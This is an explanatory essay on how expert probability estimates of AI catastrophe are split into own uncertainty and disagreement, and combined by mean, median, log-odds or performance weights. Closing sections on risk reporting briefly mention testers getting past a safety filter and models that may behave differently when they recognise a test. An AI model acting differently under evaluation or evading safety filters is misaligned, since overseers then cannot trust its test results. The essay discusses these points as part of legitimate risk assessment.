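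Two invented panels show how different causes can produce the same total. Both use the logarithmic scale, so their standard deviations are in orders of magnitude.

| | Unsure panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members' central estimates | All 1% | Half 0.1%, half 10% |
| Each member's own standard deviation | One order of magnitude | Zero |
| Average own variance | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the central estimates | 0 | 1 |
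| Total variance | 1 | 1 |
| Band one standard deviation either side of the middle | 0.1–10% | 0.1–10% |

A reader who sees only the band can't tell which panel produced it. Debate would achieve little on the unsure panel, because its members already agree. They need new evidence, such as results from experiments that nobody has run yet. On the split panel, at least half the members must be wrong, and it would help to find out which ones by comparing their reasons and testing them on questions they answer differently. The middle of the band, 1%, is the central estimate of everyone on the unsure panel, but nobody on the split panel believes it.

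In real panels, members are uncertain themselves and also disagree with each other. If each member had a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude and the members' central estimates also had a standard deviation of 0.71, each source would contribute a variance of about 0.5 and the band would again be 0.1–10%.

### What a range means for a one-off event

An expert's own uncertainty is easy to understand when it is about a quantity that someone will eventually measure, such as next year's electricity use. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and nobody will ever measure its probability, so it is less clear what an expert's range of probabilities for it describes.

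Before anyone tosses two fair coins, the chance of two heads is 25%. Once the first coin has landed, the chance will be either 0 or 50%, which average to 25%. Before the toss, someone could reasonably say "25%, with a range of 0 to 50%". The 25% is the fair price of a bet now, and the range shows where the estimate could go when more is known. Alice, the example from the 2023 debate, was in the same position, since her 20% was the weighted average of the two estimates she might hold by 2030.

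An expert on AI might think powerful systems are equally likely to prove easy to control, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 10% risk. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%. She should be willing to buy or sell de Finetti's £1 ticket at about 5p, the same price she would accept if she were certain the risk was 5.05%. The gap between her two estimates matters for other decisions, such as whether to pay for research into how hard the systems will be to control.

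This averaging causes a problem on the logarithmic scale, because large probabilities count for much more in the average than small ones. Suppose a member of the unsure panel has beliefs that follow a bell curve on that scale, centred on 1% and cut off at 100%. Her probabilities average about 5.5%. When a survey asks her for one number, she might honestly write 1%, the centre of her range, or 5.5%, the probability she should use for betting, which is about five times as high. The split panel's average is 5.05%, so even reporting the average would barely distinguish the two panels.

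To be useful here, the law of total variance has to cover the range of probabilities each expert considers possible. If it is applied to the event itself, counting a catastrophe as 1 and a safe outcome as 0, it also includes uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, which remains even for someone who is sure that the risk is 10%. The variance for an expert who gives the catastrophe probability *p* is then *p*(1 − *p*). For the split panel, the average own variance is about 0.0455 and the variance of the two central estimates is about 0.0025. The arithmetic is correct, but it attributes 95% of the total to own uncertainty, although every member is certain of her probability and half of them are wrong.

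### How the 2025 panel paper made the calculation

In their paper on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues analysed three surveys of a panel of 339 experts. For a yes/no event, such as whether AI would help to solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems, respondents gave one probability. For some quantities they gave a single estimate, and for most others they gave quartiles, the values they thought the true figure had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Only the quartile questions allow the calculation.

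Each respondent's three numbers don't specify a full distribution, so Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. They used a beta distribution for quantities with a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as dollars invested. They chose the curve whose quartiles were closest to the respondent's. They then mixed all the curves into one pooled distribution and applied the law of total variance to it.

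The organisers weighted respondents so that the panel would resemble the people they had set out to sample. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each count, as a group, for a quarter of the total. Weighting and recruitment both affect the measured disagreement, because a panel with more unusual opinions disagrees more. The organisers let invited experts suggest others, and asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

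For one question, experts forecast the share of American work hours that people would spend using generative AI. A survey had put it at about 4.1% in November 2024. The median expert expected 18% in 2030, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. The experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of that variance, or about 257, and disagreement between them made up the other 227. Taking square roots gives about 16 points for the typical expert's own uncertainty and 15 points for the spread of the experts' central estimates. These two figures don't add up to 22 because only the variances add.

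The raw answers show the same pattern without any fitted curves. A quarter of the experts gave a central estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The median expert's own quartiles were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's range of uncertainty was about as wide as the spread of central estimates across the panel.

### Results by question

Across all the quartile questions, own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. The shares varied from one question to another:

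| Experts' forecast | Year | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 7.3–34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2027 | 2.7–20.1% | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 2030 | 6.9–46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of new US drugs that AI discovered | 2027 | 1.1–6.8% | 41% | 59% |
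| Sales of new US drugs that AI discovered | 2030 | 2.4–15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| Sales of new US drugs that AI discovered | 2040 | 8.4–53.8% | 48% | 52% |

Longer deadlines widen the pooled ranges, but they don't consistently increase the share of the spread that comes from either experts' own uncertainty or the disagreement between them. For drugs, the share from own uncertainty was larger in the forecasts for 2040, while for work hours it shrank from 65% in the forecasts for 2025 to 53% in those for 2030. We therefore can't use these results to predict the shares for an event in 2100.

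The experts' comments show both uncertainty within one expert and disagreement between experts. One expert wrote of "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives", one in which people have exaggerated AI's potential and another in which they are refusing to see what is coming. A person who takes both narratives seriously has a wide range of their own, whereas two people who each firmly believed a different one would add to the disagreement on a panel. Another expert called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

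The experts' professions explained little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert on every question with a clear link to AI progress, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Separate bands for the four professions would therefore have been mostly the same, even though experts within each profession strongly disagreed.

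For members of the public, own uncertainty made up only 37% of the variance. The question about driverless cars in 2030 helps to show why such a figure needs care:

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of the central estimates | Median respondent's own quartiles | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% | 53% | 47% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 3–25% | 4–20% | 52% | 48% |
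| Public | 12% | 5–29% | 5–20% | 34% | 66% |

Superforecasters and the public gave very similar quartiles, but each person's own uncertainty accounts for 52% of the total variance among superforecasters and 34% among the public. This difference must come mainly from answers outside the middle half. Some members of the public probably gave very high central estimates, and because variance squares each answer's distance from the mean, a few such answers add a great deal to the measured disagreement.

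Experts and superforecasters show the opposite pattern. Their shares are almost identical, although the median expert's forecast is two and a half times the median superforecaster's. The shares describe the spread within each group, so they can't show a gap between the groups.

### How far to trust an even split

The 49% figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves. Quartiles don't show how far the outer quarters of a distribution extend, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. A bell curve with a variance of 1 has the same quartiles as a Laplace distribution with a variance of 1.89, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. If the disagreement on a panel also had a variance of 1, the experts' own uncertainty would be 50% of the total variance with bell curves and 65% with Laplace distributions, even though their answers would be the same.

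Variance is only one way to measure spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends several results about averages of forecasters' distributions from squared error to a broad family of accuracy measures, so a similar calculation that gives less weight to extreme answers may be possible.

A more basic doubt is whether experts' stated ranges honestly describe what they know. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes one test of this. In one part of the study, experts estimated how much AI would help people who attack smaller companies with ransomware, and each gave an uncertainty range. The researchers compared the width of each range with the expert's distance from the group's consensus, reasoning that an expert far from everyone else should allow for the possibility of being wrong and give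 a wider range.

By that standard, the split panel would fail badly, since its members are far from the middle and completely sure. But the test is valid only if the consensus is a good guide. An expert who has seen decisive evidence that the others lack should have a narrow range far from theirs.

A forecast can also be wrong when each expert is confident and the experts agree with each other. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the testing group METR had measured 3 hours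 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The law of total variance accounts for how widely opinions spread, but not for any error that everyone shares.

### What the catastrophe questions collected

All the results above concern AI's abilities and its use in the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the panel's 2026 answers about catastrophe as one median probability for each deadline and scenario of AI progress, and did not indicate that respondents had given ranges, though its summary includes quartiles for other questions in the same survey. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime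 losses in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

Quartiles for a date show an expert's uncertainty about when an event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a probability for each deadline, such as 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039. The quartiles don't show whether an expert who wrote 80% was sure of that figure or could as easily have written 50%.

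Other surveys break the risk down by severity. The University of Queensland (2026) describes one in which experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. The top level started at more than a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or a global collapse of democracy. Such answers show how bad an expert thinks things could get, but not how sure she is of each probability.

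Single answers still let analysts calculate how much experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, nearly all the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were spread roughly evenly over three orders of magnitude. An even spread of that width has a variance of 3²/12 = 0.75, or a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude. The gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians was 0.9 orders, which adds a variance of about 0.2 if the groups have equal weight and their medians stand in for their means. The variance among the AI experts was therefore more than three times the variance between the two groups.

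The experts' own uncertainty is unknown. If it were as large as their disagreement, as it was on average in the 2025 paper, a typical AI expert would also have a standard deviation of 0.87. An expert whose central estimate was the group's median of 3% would then consider anything from about 0.4% to 22% fairly plausible, and would have little reason to be sure that the median superforecaster is wrong.

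The panel's forecasts of the pace of AI progress, and of the risk at different paces, allow a rough estimate of one part of this uncertainty. In 2025, the average expert gave a 28% chance that progress up to 2030 would be slow and a 23% chance that it would be rapid, which leaves 49% for a moderate pace. The 2026 median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the risk at a moderate pace is about 4.5%, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, then for an expert with exactly these beliefs, uncertainty about the pace would give the risk a standard deviation of about a quarter of an order of magnitude, or a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

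That calculation mixes averages and medians from surveys almost a year apart, and it covers only uncertainty about the pace of progress, leaving out questions such as how hard it will be to control powerful systems. Still, it suggests that uncertainty about the pace over the next few years accounts for only a small part of any wide range an expert might have about 2100.

### What a survey would have to ask

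To separate the two kinds of spread, a survey would first need to explain what each expert's range should describe. "Give a range for the probability of extinction" is too vague, because one expert might give the range of estimates she could reach after another week of reading, and another the range she could reach after a century of research. One solution is to specify the evidence, for example by asking each expert what probability she expects to give in 2035, after seeing that decade's research. The survey could also ask for a low value she sees a 5% chance of ending up below, and a high value she sees a 5% chance of ending up above.

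The other solution is to ask about several scenarios. Each expert would give the chance that AI systems prove easy or hard to control, for example, and the risk of catastrophe in each case. The average of these risks, weighted by the chance of each scenario, should match her overall probability, so the organisers could spot inconsistent answers and ask her to revise them. This method captures only the uncertainties included in the survey.

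Experts would also need a way to write very small numbers. Consider a sceptic who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.1%, and a worried expert who thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. In percentage points, the worried expert's own variance is about 40,000 times the sceptic's. On a logarithmic scale, the sceptic is the less certain of the two, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude against about a quarter of one. If the organisers made the calculation in percentage points, the result would reflect almost only the worried experts' uncertainty. Answers of exactly zero, which some participants in the 2022 tournament gave, have no position on the logarithmic scale, so the survey would have to set a lowest possible answer or ask those respondents for an upper limit.

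The organisers would then need to publish every expert's answers, without names if necessary. Medians of the experts' quartiles aren't enough. For driverless cars, two groups had nearly the same published quartiles but differed greatly in how much of the total spread came from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts.

Asking experts for ranges takes more of their time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had five or six questions each. The 2026 question about AI catastrophe already required six probabilities, for three deadlines in each of two scenarios, and asking for a low, middle and high value each time would have tripled that to 18. A survey could save time by asking for ranges at only one deadline, such as 2100, and single probabilities at the others.

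## How many estimates are combined into one number

To give a panel one consensus band, a report must first combine the experts' estimates into one number. The simplest rules are the mean and the median. Many forecasting specialists prefer the geometric mean of odds, and some risk analysts give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The same panel can fall in different bands depending on the rule used.

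### Ten invented estimates

Suppose five forecasters and five domain experts each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 3% |
| Domain experts | 0.5%, 4%, 15%, 20%, 50% |

As in the real studies, the groups overlap, since the most worried forecaster is above the least worried expert. The highest estimate is 2,500 times the lowest. The three simple rules give these results:

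| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 0.75% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Domain experts | 17.9% | 15% | 9.0% |
| All ten | 9.3% | 1.75% | 1.4% |

All three figures for the full panel fall in the 1–10% band, but only two of the ten people gave estimates in that band (3% and 4%). Five gave lower estimates and three gave higher ones. The group medians, 0.2% and 15%, fall in the bands on either side. The experts' band also depends on the rule used to combine their estimates, because their geometric mean of odds is just under 10%, in a different band from their median.

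### The mean

Statisticians also call the mean the linear pool. For *n* estimates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

*P* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ

An organiser who trusts some people more than others can give each person a separate weight instead of 1/*n*, as long as the weights add up to 1.

The mean is the right way to combine the estimates if one of the ten panel members has the correct probability and nobody can tell which one. Each member then has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 9.3%.

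The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. The expert who gave 50% contributes 5 of the 9.3 percentage points, and the three most worried experts together contribute 8.5. If the highest estimate were 90% instead of 50%, the mean would be 13.3% and the panel would move into the top band. Changes to the low estimates barely affect the mean. If the most sceptical forecaster went from 0.02% to one in a billion, it would fall by only 0.002 percentage points.

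### The median

An organiser finds the median by putting the estimates in order and taking the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of estimates. The median makes sense when some answers are probably mistakes or exaggerations but nobody knows which. The panel's median stays at 1.75% if the highest estimate rises to 99% or the lowest falls to zero, even if the person who changed their estimate had just seen decisive evidence.

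The median can be sensitive to changes in the middle of the panel. The fifth and sixth estimates are 0.5% and 3%. If the forecaster at 3% had written 1%, the median would have fallen from 1.75% to 0.75%, which is in the 0.1–1% band. The mean would have fallen only from 9.3% to 9.1%.

### The geometric mean of odds

This rule, also known as the logarithmic pool, works in three steps:

1. Convert each probability to odds: *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ).
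2. Multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root: *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).
3. Convert back to a probability: *P* = *O* / (1 + *O*).

For the example panel, *O* is about 0.014, or odds of 1 to 71, which is a probability of 1.4%. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the rule amounts to taking the ordinary mean of the log odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out.

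The conversion to odds is necessary because geometric means of probabilities don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the panel's ten probabilities of catastrophe is 1.25%, and the geometric mean of their ten probabilities of no catastrophe is 89%. Rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives 1.4% for catastrophe again.

Log odds measure the strength of evidence, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. Pooling this way therefore treats an estimate of 0.02% as a sign that the expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two experts at 0.1% and 50%, whose logarithmic pool is about 3%. The mean of their estimates is about 25%.

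A single very low estimate can change the band. If the most sceptical forecaster on the example panel had written 0.0005% instead of 0.02%, the pooled figure would be 0.96%, which is in the 0.1–1% band. An estimate of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other nine estimates are. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered zero, so an analyst would have to change those answers before using this rule on their estimates.

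### Cooke's performance weights

The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. An analyst asks each expert about quantities whose true values the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the analyst asks for three values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

If an expert's ranges are honest and accurate, about 5% of the true values will be below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. With *s* for the shares that actually occur, *p* for the ideal shares and *N* for the number of questions, the mismatch is

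2*N* Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The analyst gets it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose true values split 1, 9, 9 and 1 matches the ideal exactly and scores 1. A split of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. A split of 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means the expert's ranges missed the truth half the time, scores about 0.00014.

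The analyst weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get zero weight. The combined estimate is the weighted mean of the experts' answers. Because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, one or two people often receive most of the weight. An extreme estimate can therefore change the result a lot or not at all, depending on how well the expert who gave it did on the test.

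Performance weights could put the example panel's combined estimate in any of three bands. If the weights within each group are equal, the estimate is in the 1–10% band when the experts have between 1.4% and 54% of the total weight. It falls to the 0.1–1% band if they have less and rises to the top band if they have more.

The method assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the question of interest, and there are no test questions about human extinction. The analyst's choice of questions could also decide which group receives the weight. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts did better on AI benchmarks and superforecasters did better on climate technology. Cooke's test also checks ranges for measurable quantities, while a panel on AI catastrophe gives probabilities that nobody can measure. An analyst could still apply the weights to those probabilities, but that would go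 beyond what the test had checked.

### A survey whose band depends on the rule

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the choice between median and mean changes the band. The median answer to the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, in the 1–10% band, and the mean was 16.2%, in the top band. A newspaper could accurately report either as the average researcher's view.

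According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. At least 5% of the researchers gave 70% or more, and their answers contributed at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. At least another 5%, or about 66 people, answered 0%.

Those zeros would make the geometric mean of odds zero. An analyst could replace them with a small number, on the assumption that the researchers had rounded down, but the choice of number affects the result. If 5% of the answers were zeros, replacing them with 0.1% would give a pooled figure about 1.4 times as high as replacing them with 0.0001%.

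In the 2024 round, both the median and the mean fell in the top band. The 241 language models that answered the same question had a mean of 10.2%, almost equal to their median. Their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. When a panel's estimates are close together, the method used to combine them matters much less.

### The dispute over the mean and the geometric mean

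Supporters of the mean point out that it keeps probabilities adding up correctly. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome a probability of 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%.

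This problem can change which band an estimate falls in. Suppose an AI catastrophe could come from misuse or from loss of control, but not from both. One expert puts misuse at 10% and loss of control at 0.1%, and another says the reverse. Both put the total risk at 10.1%, so pooling their totals gives 10.1% under either the mean or the geometric mean of odds. But if an organiser asks about the two routes separately, the geometric mean of odds is about 1% for each, and the total is 2.1%. One proposed remedy is to rescale the pooled probabilities of all the outcomes, including no catastrophe, so that they add up to 100%. This raises the total only to 2.3%, still far from the experts' shared figure. The mean gives 10.1% whether the organiser pools the totals or the separate routes.

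Supporters of the geometric mean also make a consistency argument, which is that pooling estimates before or after updating on new evidence gives the same result. Suppose the example panel learns something that everyone agrees is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each member can update by Bayes' rule before the organiser pools the estimates, or the organiser can pool first and update the result. With the geometric mean of odds, both orders give 12.3%. With the mean, pooling first gives 50.7% and updating first gives 29.1%.

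Supporters of the mean reply that the evidence should also change how much the organiser trusts each member. The worried experts thought such evidence more likely than the sceptics did, so they deserve more weight once it arrives. If the organiser multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the evidence, the mean gives 50.7% in both orders. This answers the objection, but few survey organisers adjust their weights this way.

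The essay also warns that one unreliable person can move an average of log odds without limit. In reply, a commenter describes a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like a very good investment. Another commenter imagines the same ten estimates for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guessed from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The geometric mean of odds would be about one in 20 million, which is far too low.

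The two cases have identical numbers but opposite correct answers, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both. For AI, the right way to combine estimates depends on whether the expert who estimates 50% resembles the confused lottery player or the person who checked the database, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the risk.

The geometric mean of odds mostly does best in tests on questions with known answers. Commenters on the essay report that the geometric mean and the median consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In one comparison on 847 resolved questions, the average penalty for inaccuracy was 0.409 for the geometric mean, 0.417 for the median and 0.438 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the mean's penalty to 0.392, so weighting mattered more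 than the choice of rule.

This evidence is weaker for AI catastrophe than it looks. The comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it didn't test how to combine 0.02% with 50%. The geometric mean of odds is also usually further from 50% than the mean of the probabilities, which gives it an advantage when forecasters tend to be too cautious. In a simulation by another of the essay's commenters, the experts saw the same stream of evidence but stopped watching at different times. The geometric mean of odds did better because extreme forecasts tended to come from the experts who had watched longest. Nobody knows whether the people with extreme views on AI are also the best informed.

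The choice between the two rules also depends on how one wants to penalize errors. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes pools that guarantee the largest possible improvement over trusting an expert at random. That pool is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, and the geometric mean of odds if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For experts at 10% and 50%, the two pools are 30% and 25%. The squared error is nearly the same for forecasts of 0.01% and 1%, while the logarithmic penalty differs greatly between them if the event happens. For a decision about expected deaths, the mean has an advantage because expected deaths are proportional to the probability.

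Both rules can fail when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from 50%, and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 10%, but either rule gives 25%. Some analysts correct for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. A power of 1.5 lowers the example panel's 1.4% to 0.17%, which falls in a lower band. But if the two experts had started from 10% and each had risen to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 50%, and the correction would push the pooled estimate below 25%. The correction is hard to justify for AI catastrophe, where experts started from different places and have mostly read the same arguments.

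### Keith's case against combining

David Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that climate policy analysts should often not combine expert judgments at all. He and Granger Morgan had recently published a study of climate scientists' subjective estimates. His central objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

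Suppose the organiser of the example panel invites five more people from one group, and they give the same estimates as the five from that group already on the panel.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five forecasters and five experts | 9.3% | 1.75% | 1.4% |
| Five forecasters and ten experts | 12.2% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Ten forecasters and five experts | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

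The additional people bring no new opinions or arguments, but they can raise the mean by a band or lower the other two figures by a band. An organiser can prevent this by giving each group a fixed share of the weight, but must then choose the shares.

Keith's alternative is to work out what follows from each expert's estimate separately. If every estimate supports the same policy, nobody needs a combined figure. If they don't, a combined figure hides the disagreement that matters most. Hanania raises a similar worry about AI Impacts' 2024 results in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He thinks that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI researchers don't have one.

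Pooling has a good record on ordinary short-range questions, including those in the 2022 tournament. Keith's objection is stronger when experts have different basic pictures of how the world works, as the two camps did in the 2023 debate. Averaging a sceptic's 0.12% with a concerned participant's 20% gives about 10%, a figure neither would defend.

The main problem with refusing to combine estimates is that a government can adopt only one policy at a time. A minister who receives ten separate estimates must still decide how much to trust each one, and may do so less carefully than an analyst would. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and dispute them.

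## How AI risk reports use bands now

Few of the organisations that rate AI risk for governments or the public combine estimates by any of these rules. Usually one company or government department judges the risk and publishes its rating as a band or a word. Readers often can't tell how many people's estimates went into the rating or how much those estimates differed.

### Nine likelihood levels and the highest estimate

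Wisakanto and colleagues have turned their framework into a spreadsheet for assessing one AI system at a time. It is an early version, still in user testing. Assessors place each possible disaster on one of nine likelihood levels. The top level, LL-8, runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one, LL-0, covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The eight levels above LL-0 span twelve orders of magnitude, so some must be wider than a factor of ten. The researchers probably use 1:1 to mean one in one, or certainty, because odds of 1:1 are literally an even chance, which would leave no level for a 70% risk.

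An assessor starts with a feature of the system, such as its knowledge of biochemistry, and writes out a chain of events leading from it to some harm. She rates the harm on a six-level severity scale and then estimates the probability of each link in the chain, as Carlsmith did for the six steps of his argument. In a simple case, the links are that the AI has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Test results can support an estimate for one link. If testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, for example, she would treat this as partial evidence and ask how closely the test resembled the scenario. She then combines the probabilities, compares the result with the framework's reference examples and picks a likelihood level. The spreadsheet converts the severity and likelihood levels into a risk level between 0 and 9.

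Picking a band for every link in the chain gives a much wider final range than multiplying point estimates and picking a band at the end. Suppose an assessor gives three links probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.5%. If she recorded only a tenfold band for each, they would be 10–100%, 10–100% and 1–10%, and the product could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold range.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that the width of the bands replaces uncertainty figures, which assessors would find laborious to produce. But each band's width is the same for everyone, so an assessor who is sure the risk is 3% and one who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50% may choose the same level.

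The researchers strongly recommend having a team do the assessment. Members first make separate estimates. If the estimates differ greatly, the members compare their assumptions and may revise their figures, but they don't have to agree. The team then keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk. If the ten members of the example panel used this rule and nobody changed their mind, the team would record 50%, and the nine lower estimates would have no effect on the rating.

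The result also depends on the size of the team. Suppose members' final estimates are scattered around 1% in a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest estimate would typically be about 15% in a team of five and 35% in a team of ten, even though the larger team has no more reason to worry. Discussion that brings the estimates closer together would reduce this effect.

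The spreadsheet then takes the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the system, and reports the highest of those as the overall figure. It also counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. These counts show how much the scenarios differ, but not how much the assessors disagreed. A reader would have to search the team's log of written reasons to learn of a dissenting assessor.

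### What the EU accepts as an estimate

Wisakanto and colleagues say their framework could help companies meet the requirements in a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has a chapter on safety and security that sets out one way for companies with the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs in *AI Act Documents*.

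A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can express the estimate as a score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in numbers, words or both. The examples in the Code range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore make the same estimate, with one reporting it as "moderate" and the other as "1–5%", and a regulator couldn't tell that they agreed.

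The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that didn't reveal everything the model can do. In its report to the EU's AI Office, it must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. The Code doesn't require it to get estimates from several people or report how much those estimates differed. The public may see even less, because companies only have to publish a summary of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

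Companies must also forecast when their models will reach the next level of dangerous ability. They can give these forecasts as ranges of dates or as probability distributions, which show more of the uncertainty than a single word would. At a meeting described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that had signed the Code discussed combining their forecasts into one industry-wide forecast, which would let each company compare its own with everyone else's. But if the companies published only the average, outsiders wouldn't learn that one of them expected a dangerous ability years before the others.

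### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Companies often release a model with a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's 2026 cards include a verbal rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its makers' intentions.

In May, Anthropic (2026) rated the catastrophic risks from releasing Claude Opus 4.8 as "low". It rated the risk from misalignment alone as "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave a risk rating of "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning signs of misalignment and again gave a rating of "very low". By September, Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk had risen to "low".

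Anthropic doesn't appear to have attached a probability to either phrase. If "very low" meant 0.01–0.1% and "low" meant 0.1–1%, the change between July and September could be a rise from 0.09% to 0.11%, which hardly matters, or from 0.01% to almost 1%, nearly a hundredfold. Readers can at least learn from the comparisons with earlier models that the risk rose while the label stayed the same, but not by how much.

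Each rating also covers one model, whereas most survey estimates cover all AI systems over many years. If each of 50 releases carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 4.9%, and at 1% each it would be about 39%. A reader could reasonably call either 0.1% or 1% low for a single release. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the next decade therefore doesn't contradict his employer's rating, since 50 releases with a risk of only about 0.2% each would reach 10%. His estimate also covers future models that may be much more dangerous than those of 2026.

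Anthropic sets the rating from its own assessment and doesn't show the range of views among its staff. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the evidence for the "very low" rating. It points out that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and that Anthropic uses AI models as judges. If the judges miss the same problems as the model they assess, their agreement adds little evidence. The essay argues that the evidence doesn't justify as much reassurance as Anthropic gives, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

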